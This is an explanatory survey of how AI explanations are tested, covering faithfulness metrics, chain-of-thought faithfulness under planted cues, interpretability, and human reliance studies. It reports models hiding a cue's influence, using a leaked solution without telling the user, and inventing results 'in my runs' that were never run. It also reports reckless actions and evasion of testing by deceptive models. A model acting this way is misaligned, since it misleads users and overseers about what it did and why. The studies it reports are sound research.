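Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus to find out which measures are reliable. A good measure should give nearly the same result after a tiny change to the image or the network that leaves the prediction intact, and a clearly different result after a change that disrupts the prediction. MetaQuantus gives each measure a score from 0 to 1 for how well it meets these requirements. Of ten measures tested on a standard collection of photographs, pixel-flipping, a form of deletion, scored highest at 0.70. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the explanation's summed scores for random groups of inputs with the effect of removing those groups, scored lowest at 0.48.

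These figures concern consistency, but a consistent measure can still measure the wrong thing. Testing for this requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful to the model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates such pairs by editing a language model, and uses them to test measures of how faithful a model's written explanations are. Each measure's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the more faithful explanation higher. Choosing at random would score about 50%.

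Shanklin and colleagues doubt that better measurement would end the disagreement, because an attribution score can mean several things. A high score for debt could mean that the output would fall sharply without the debt, that debt matters more than income, or only that debt belongs on a short list of reasons. A tester has to decide which meaning to check and what to compare the case with, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that these choices depend on the explanation's purpose.

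They apply this to the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants, which must give the main reasons for refusal. The official commentary on the rule describes two ways to find these reasons. The lender can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those at or just above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 20 for debt. If the average near the pass mark is 30 for income and 25 for debt, the main reason is income, where the applicant falls furthest short. If the average of all applicants is 30 for income and 40 for debt, the main reason is debt. Both comparisons describe the scoring system correctly, so faithfulness alone is not enough to choose between them.

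### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) call this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often encountered it. They then compared six popular methods on four datasets. One measure was rank agreement, the share of the top inputs that two methods put in the same position. If one method ranks the top inputs as debt, income and age, and another ranks them as debt, age and income, the rank agreement is one in three because only debt is in the same position, even though both methods name the same inputs.

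For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so two methods typically gave the same rank to about one word or none. Agreement on photographs varied more. When the inputs were whole regions of a picture, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case, and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. When the inputs were single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

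Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right. For the model 2a + b, one method may report the weights and another the weights multiplied by the inputs. Their charts look similar, so a reader may not know that they show different quantities. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to resolve the conflict.

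Explanations can also differ between equally accurate models, even when each is perfectly faithful to its own model. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, used SHAP to explain different kinds of model with similar accuracy on five datasets. The explanations varied greatly when the models had fewer than 128 training cases, and grew more alike with more data. If a bank can choose between two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other on debt, the reason it gives a refused applicant depends on which model it chooses. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a check for a subtler difference between equally accurate models. When two of them share the same most important input, it tests whether changing that input moves both predictions in the same direction.

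A third kind of variation is between nearly identical inputs. Yeh and colleagues measure it by the largest change in the explanation Φ (capital phi) within a small distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖.

A stability test detects an explanation whose main reason switches from debt to income when the applicant earns one dollar more. Krishna and colleagues cite studies by Ghorbani, Slack and others in which popular explanation methods were unstable in this way. People can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading.

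A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, since one that never changes gets a perfect stability score but explains nothing. If a decision tree splits applicants at an income of $30,000, a faithful explanation has to change at that point because the tree follows a different branch. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scrambling a network's weights greatly increased infidelity but barely affected max-sensitivity. However, Yeh and colleagues improved both stability and faithfulness in most cases by averaging the explanations of slightly altered copies of each input.

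### Must an explanation of an opaque model be wrong?

Rudin argues that no test could find a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation, because an explanation that matched the model in every respect would be the model, and the organisation could use it in place of the original. Any explanation simpler than its model must therefore be wrong about some cases, and Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions need models that people can read directly.

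The argument is strong against a surrogate presented as a description of the whole model, but weaker against a more limited explanation, which can be incomplete without being false. For example, if a counterfactual explanation states that an applicant would have been approved with $1,000 less debt, the bank can run the model again with the lower debt to check whether that is exactly true.

Approximate explanations can also be informative when they are partly false. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that people predicted a simulated AI's decisions less well when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but found no conclusive difference at 85%.

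Rudin's remaining objection is that readers seldom know which part of an approximate explanation is wrong. A developer looking for faults can check each explanation with another test, so explanations that are right nine times in ten may save a lot of work, but a refused applicant usually gets only one explanation and has no access to the model to check it.

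## Do the reasons a language model writes count as explanations?

Under the ISO/IEC draft, a language model's written reasons count as an explanation if they justify its decision, even if they don't faithfully describe how the model reached it. In tests on recent models, the written reasons often left out something that changed the answer.

### How a model writes reasons before it answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, which typically rewards correct final answers.

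Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe two steps. The model reads a question x and generates reasoning c, then reads x and c together and generates an answer y. The probability of an answer is therefore

P(y | x) = sum over all c of P(c | x) × P(y | x, c).

The last term contains x as well as c, so the question can affect the answer without passing through the written reasoning. The model could write about an applicant's debts when the postcode produced the refusal, as in the earlier loan example. Or the postcode might lead it to write a harsher account of the debts, which might then lead to the refusal. In the second case the reasoning helps produce the answer but still leaves out the postcode's role. Rewarding correct answers does not by itself discourage either outcome.

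### Testing with a planted cue

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the standard test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. They added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer credited to an authority, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that when a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

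Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers publish the weights, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a cue. Suppose it chooses B.
2. It gets the same question with a cue pointing to a wrong option, say C. The cue may state that a Stanford professor favours C, that the model chose C in an earlier conversation, or that a stolen answer key lists C.
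3. If the model now chooses C, the cue counts as having changed the answer. All other cases are left out.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it openly relies on the cue.

The score is the share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue. Across five kinds of written cue, 10,276 answers changed, and Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%.

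Young also used a second method that searched for telltale phrases and then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The last two columns of the table come from a cruder keyword search.

| Model | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second method | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
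| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor cue, the rate was 97.3% under the second method and 53.9% under the main judge. The professor appeared in most of the reasoning, but often without an acknowledgement that the model relied on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is not evidence of progress since Anthropic's 39%, because Young's cues were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and the model may have changed.

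Models acknowledged social pressure least often. The main judge found an acknowledgement in 35.5% of cases when the cue was the model's supposed earlier answer, compared with 79.4% when it was the stolen answer key. This is worrying for lenders, because a loan file is more likely to contain a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision than a stolen answer key.

On average, keywords for the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgement of the cue, but a simpler possibility is that some final answers are too short to give any reasons. Either way, an applicant who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the cue.

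A newer test uses a less artificial cue, a solution left in the files of a programming task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that 70.1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. The sample was small, and the test covered only the final message.

Models can also give unfaithful reasons on ordinary questions, with nothing planted in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for this by looking for contradictions. If a model answers yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", and argues differently each time, at least one of the arguments was probably made to fit the answer. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

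### Is leaving something out the same as being unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object that the cue test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation involves so many operations that any readable explanation has to leave most of them out. An explanation that omits the cue may still describe other parts of the computation correctly.

They first ran the cue test on three small models, which classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those texts. One replaces the whole text with three dots, and if the answer changes, the text was contributing to it. In many settings more than 20% of the texts passed, and in one setting 60% did. Another test alters the model's weights so that it "unlearns" a single step of the reasoning. For one of the models, at least half of the texts that could be tested passed. The two tests gave different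 results for which models were more faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how often a model mentions the cue if it gets several attempts. If n attempts end in the cued answer and c of them mention the cue, the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of 20 attempts mention the cue, the chance is 10% with one attempt and about 45% with five. For the professor cue, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the cue was a hidden tag or a pattern of black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor cue as a sign of incompleteness, since more attempts would not help a model that was truly unfaithful.

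This shows that a developer can learn more by sampling many explanations, but it doesn't help the applicant who gets only one. The rise could also occur if the model's explanations are usually unfaithful and occasionally faithful.

Their last argument is that a model's written reasoning isn't always made up after the decision. They found that the reasoning can carry part of a cue's influence to the answer even when it never mentions the cue. But such reasoning can still mislead. In the loan example, the postcode can lead to a harsher account of the debts, which then causes the refusal, and a reader who wants to know whether the lender discriminates by postcode gets the wrong impression. The harm from an omission depends on how much the reader needs the missing fact, and it is large when that fact is the reason to object.

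### Removing a sentence at a time

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on judging the sentiment of short texts and solving school mathematics problems. It removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time. The answers of some models trained with reinforcement learning to reason depended much more on individual steps.

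The paper calls reasoning "decorative" if the answer does not need it, which may be too harsh. When two sentences make the same point, the model can lose one and still reach its answer, as with duplicated inputs in a deletion test. A sentence can also correctly describe a calculation that the model can do without writing it down. Still, the result shows that readers can't assume every written step was needed, so a mistake in one step doesn't show that the answer depends on that step.

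### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Another approach tests whether a model's explanation lets readers predict its answers to related questions, without examining how the model works. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model writes that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about eagles was right.

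Researchers show people a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then ask them to predict the model's answers to related questions. Precision is the share of these predictions that match the model's actual answers. Generality is the variety of questions for which the explanation helps people predict the model's answer.

An explanation for refusing a loan might be that the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income. The reader would then expect the model to refuse someone with the same finances but a different postcode. If it approves that person, the explanation has failed. If the reader makes eight such predictions and six are right, the precision is 75%.

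Chen and colleagues found that explanations from 2023 models had low precision, and that how precise an explanation was did not correlate with how plausible it seemed. The second finding matters more because it means people's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it describes the model.

The method is harder to apply when the output is a long text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that explains a news summary by saying that summaries should include the key event. A reader can predict that the model's summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony but cannot predict the exact wording, so the test has to compare content.

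High precision does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. People may predict a model's answers well because they know the right answers themselves, so a tester should also measure how well they predict without the explanation. Zaman and Srivastava point out that an explanation can allow good predictions and still omit a cue. Testers would discover the postcode's influence only if they thought to change it.

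### Does readable reasoning cost capability?

The available comparisons are indirect. In Young's study, the more accurate models generally acknowledged the cues more often. The six most accurate did so in 78% of cases on average, and the other six in 60%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale ranked first in both accuracy and acknowledgment. The number of parameters made little difference.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, however, reports that the reasoning of Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had trained by then, was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November testers found that a stronger successor communicated more clearly, though this may refer to its answers and not its reasoning.

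None of this measures how much performance a model loses when it has to keep its reasoning readable. To measure that, a developer would have to train two versions of one model, identical except for this requirement, and compare their scores.

For some tasks, it is possible to guarantee that the reasons are faithful. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a short program and the computer runs it to get the answer. The program is then how the answer was actually derived, although we still can't see how the model produced the translation. The method has a narrower range of uses, since most open-ended questions can't be turned into a program.

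### Looking inside the model

Internal methods avoid relying on what the model writes. Inside a language model, each token has a long list of numbers, called an activation, at every layer. Single numbers rarely mean anything, because networks store more concepts than they have neurons and mix them together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to separate them. It rewrites an activation x as

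x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e,

where each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, each a is how strongly that feature is present, nearly all the a's are zero, and e is whatever is left over. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as hedging or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can strengthen or weaken one and see how the output changes, which is direct evidence that the feature matters.

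Attribution graphs can be tested more closely than most written explanations. An attribution graph connects the features active for one output and estimates how much each contributes to the next. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

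But such an account is incomplete. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports that researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, they had found about 3% at most. Suppose "refuse" beats "approve" by ten points in a loan decision, and the known features account for six. The influence of the applicant's postcode could be in the other four. A circuit may also explain less than it seems to. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of one large model that handled a particular task, but these parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

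Anthropic's September system card uses a newer tool, which describes an activation in a sentence. In one example, the model had no way to run code but wrote that its new game strategy had won decisively "in my runs". According to the tool's descriptions of the activations at those words, the model had never run the strategy and was inventing the result. In other cases, the model discussed at length whether to take a harmful action, but the tool's descriptions suggested that it had decided before the discussion began.

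The invented result is good evidence for the tool, because the model's lack of code tools independently confirms the readout. Nothing comparable confirms the claim about the early decisions. The readout is generated text, so it needs tests of faithfulness too. Anthropic drew the examples mostly from an early version of the model and from conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

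### Should developers understand powerful models before they release them?

Amodei argues that AI systems will soon be so autonomous, and so central to the economy and national security, that it would be "basically unacceptable" for people not to know how they work. He doubts that behavioural tests can show whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would behave well when tested. He wants something like a medical scan that finds most problems in a model, and thought in 2025 that this was likely within five to ten years. As evidence of progress, he cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some by examining the model's internals. But he feared that very powerful systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He also opposed making such scans compulsory, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify.

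Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reply in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the goal itself is probably mistaken. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and they see little chance of compressing its behaviour into a paragraph a person could grasp. If that were possible, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. A compressed account would also leave out the rare cases, where many of the dangers lie. They add that a decade of research has produced little of practical value. When Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline.

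The compression argument is persuasive against a complete account of a model, but weaker against an account of one output, which may involve only a small part of what the model has learned, as in the Dallas example. Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour studying patterns across many neurons inside a model, and using those patterns to control its behaviour without tracing each step.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, takes a position between these two. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he expects no current line of research, internal or behavioural, to give highly reliable assurance about superintelligent systems, but he still considers interpretability worth funding as one safeguard among several. If he is right, requiring developers to reliably understand such a system before releasing it would amount to a ban. In *Our Pivot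 To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, he said his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to methods it could test on specific safety problems.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 fit this more modest role. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing its greatly increased capabilities. *claude mythos preview*, a third-party summary, reports that Anthropic had earlier delayed internal use of the model as an agent for 24 hours while a team that included interpretability researchers ran about a dozen checks. In June, internal analyses indicated that Mythos 5 represented some of its reckless actions as transgressions while it was taking them. Anthropic still rated the misalignment risk very low and released the model, giving broad access only to the version with extra safeguards. In September, it raised that rating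 to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. It judged that the internal readouts from Mythos 5.1 showed no sign of significant misalignment, and released that model too.

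## How is it tested whether an explanation helps its user, and what have the tests found?

An explanation is useful if it helps its reader predict, decide or contest something, and even a perfectly faithful explanation may not do that. Researchers test this by giving people explanations and measuring what they do next. In several recent experiments, explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, but there is less evidence that they help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

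### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests into three levels, according to who takes part and how close the task is to real work. In an application-grounded test, experts use the explanation in their own job or something close to it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test of a system that recommends insulin doses and explains them, which Zhongshan Hospital began using in December 2022. Eight clinicians used the records of 40 patients to choose doses without AI, with the AI's dose, and with the dose plus an explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those of an expert panel.

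In a human-grounded test, people do a simplified task that requires no expertise. Stefanowski reports a survey in which 148 people looked at photographs of well-known animals, each with up to six saliency maps, and picked the best one or two. Maps from a prototype network, the kind of model that Rudin recommends for bird photographs, got 1,045 points, while those from the other two methods got 763 and 643. Such surveys are cheap, but this one shows only which maps people liked. Presentation also matters, since the methods' different graphical styles confused people in a pilot and the researcher had to redraw all the maps in one style.

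A functionally grounded test involves no people. A program calculates a score, as in the deletion test for faithfulness.

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned testing with people in their titles or abstracts, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had done any. This is probably an undercount, because the search missed papers that mention their participants only in the main text, but Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to just 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested with users. Both figures include tests on lay people, so tests with experts on real tasks are even rarer.

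Medicine does somewhat better. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) examined 274 healthcare papers that had looked promising at first screening. Of these, 84 had no user study and 18 had tested people without the relevant knowledge, such as non-medical users judging breast cancer predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. It rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, which would include the insulin study.

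### What researchers measure

Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect. Participants rate, often on a scale from 1 to 7, how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the AI. Suh and colleagues found that in many papers, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought the system was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

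A more demanding measure is whether people can predict the model's output. Baer and colleagues tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted wavy curves into two classes. The AI put a curve in class A if it had a peak in one particular stretch, and in class B if it had a valley there. The curves had many other peaks and valleys, so people needed the explanation, a heatmap over the curve, to know where to look. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

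The researchers shifted the heatmap so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch of the curve. Average accuracy was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. With fully correct heatmaps, some people did very well and others hardly better than chance, and only 14 of the 51 could state the rule. With 70% or 55% coverage, nobody got more than 75% of the curves right. A faithful explanation therefore made good predictions possible, but many people still did not make them.

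Another measure is whether people notice the model's errors, as in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog-breed classifiers. People who can predict a model's outputs do not necessarily notice its errors. In an experiment published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Seeing the workings of a model with only two inputs helped people predict its outputs. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

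Decision accuracy is closer to what a hospital or bank cares about. Because the AI's answer alone usually helps, a fair test compares people who see only the answer with people who also see an explanation. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of questions right by themselves, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. A study that compared only the first and last scores would have attributed a gain of almost 12 points to the explanation. The explanation didn't improve accuracy, although people's confidence went up. They could have done much better by copying the AI, which they knew had been right about 76% of the time.

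### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Decision accuracy does not show how people reached their decisions. Someone who always agrees with a good model will be accurate without any judgement. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer once, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. They calculate two rates:

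reliance on the AI = switches to the AI's answer / cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

self-reliance = refusals to switch / cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

Suppose that in 40 cases a person's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 24 of them. Their reliance on the AI is 24/40, or 0.6. In another 20 cases the person's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, and the person keeps their answer in eight. Their self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.4. Someone who judged the advice perfectly would score 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on reliance on the AI and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1. The person in the example ends up right in 32 of the 60 cases, and would have been right in 40 by always following the AI.

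The rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement the final answer reflects. Other researchers count differently, and the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main approaches. It notes that there is little research on whether they are valid across fields.

Schemmer and colleagues used their measure to test explanations on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that had most influenced it, highlighted by LIME. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half, which gave people many chances to reject wrong advice.

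| Outcome | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the AI when it was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Self-reliance when the AI was wrong | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before the verdict | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the verdict | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Highlighting made people more willing to accept correct advice, though the result was borderline (p = 0.05). The small fall in self-reliance could easily be chance. The change in accuracy from before to after the advice was significantly better with highlighting, but people given explained advice were not significantly more accurate than people working alone.

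How much this sort of explanation helps depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the measured rates are accurate and a person and the AI disagree on 100 reviews. Highlighting then leads to about seven more correct final answers if the AI is right on 80 of the reviews, and about three or four more if it is right on 50. If it is right on only 20, the gain disappears, because the extra wrong advice that people accept cancels out the extra right advice. Experiments with different AI systems can therefore produce different results about explanations even if people react to them in the same way.

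### How much could the explanation have helped?

A two-point gain from an explanation may be disappointing, or it may be close to the most anyone could achieve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to tell which. In its example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5.

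Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. With no information about individual patients, doing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.4 on average and doing none scores 0.5, so the best possible score is 0.5. Now suppose a scan divides patients into two equal groups, one in which 70% are ill and one in which 10% are. An ideal user does biopsies only in the high-risk group. The score is 0.7 there and 0.5 in the other group, or 0.6 on average. In general,

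possible gain = best score using everything known about the case − best score using nothing,

which is 0.1 here. Researchers then measure

actual gain = people's average score with the explanation − their score without it.

If real doctors score 0.53 without the explanation and 0.55 with it, they have gained 0.02.

The most any explanation could help depends on how well people decide without one. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal user who already has the scan and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation, because a program computed it from those two things. An explanation can help only people who fail to use everything the scan shows, and it can't help doctors whose own decisions already separate the two groups perfectly. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot in which people decide without explanations, to see whether there is anything to gain.

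They applied this to two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, using one of three kinds of explanation. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, using one of four kinds.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Influential words highlighted | +10 points |
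| Deceptive reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 points |
| Deceptive reviews | Random words highlighted | +7 points |
| Positive or negative reviews | Four kinds, on two sets of reviews | −2 to +1 points |

People are poor at spotting fake reviews, so they had a lot to gain from help. But they can already tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations contained almost no information that their own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues conclude that the analysis would have predicted the failure before anyone ran the study.

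The random highlighting contained no information about the model but produced most of the benefit of the real highlighting, which is the most awkward result for anyone who values faithfulness. One possible reason is that any highlighting makes an AI's verdict look better supported, so people accept it more often, which helps those who are bad at the task. Without this control, researchers would have attributed the whole ten points to the explanation's content.

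Guo and colleagues also tried the method on explanations of a language model's internals. Another language model, standing in for a person, had to judge whether the first model's training data had included toxic comments. The three most informative features contained almost all the useful information, but the judge's accuracy rose by only two points with three features and four with five. Because the judge was not a person, the result is only weak evidence about human auditors.

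### When explanations raise agreement with wrong outputs

Bansal and colleagues' study became known as evidence that explanations can cause blind trust. According to Schemmer and colleagues' summary of the early experiments, highlighting influential words in that study made people's reliance on the AI less appropriate, while a version that adapted to the AI's confidence made it more appropriate. Highlighting or scoring inputs for a single case helped in two of the summary's other experiments, harmed in one and had no effect in another.

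Newer experiments use explanations written by language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, but their accuracy did not change. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement came in cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the AI's prediction were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

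*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) had a better result. It showed people either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each type of data, with or without a written explanation. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with combined recommendations and 3.8 with separate ones. When the AI was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations made people better judges of the advice, because they increased agreement with wrong advice about as much as with right advice.

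Explanations that show similar past cases seem to have stronger effects, both good and bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that they increased reliance on correct advice more than explanations that score individual inputs did. They also lowered self-reliance by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points compared with no explanation.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 still reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

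An explanation of a wrong answer can also help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* asked people without medical training to interpret radiology reports. In some tasks, the person and the AI both started with a wrong answer, and the person switched to the right one after reading the AI's explanation. The paper suggests that explanations can prompt people to reflect on their own decisions. Schemmer and colleagues' two rates would not capture this benefit, because they exclude cases in which the person and the AI start with the same answer.

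### What happens with clinicians

Results are also mixed for experts, who might use explanations better than lay people because they have more knowledge to check them against. Of 13 medical studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse.

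*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports one of the clearer gains from explanations, in a test of 76 dermatologists looking for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The average of their sensitivity and specificity was 79.9% with only the AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. The gain was significant but uneven, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

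Explanations also affected people very differently in a smaller experiment. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw similar image parts from the training data. The last improvement was not significant, but with only ten people the study could have missed a real one. Explanations raised one clinician's agreement with the model from 49% to 98% of images and lowered another's from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and prior opinion of AI did not predict who would benefit. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by accepting all its estimates.

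The largest recent experiment with doctors gave the most favourable result for explanations, with a complication. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other three each saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

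| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The step-by-step argument beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points. But asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Some of the radiologists' gain may therefore have come from better advice rather than from the explanation.

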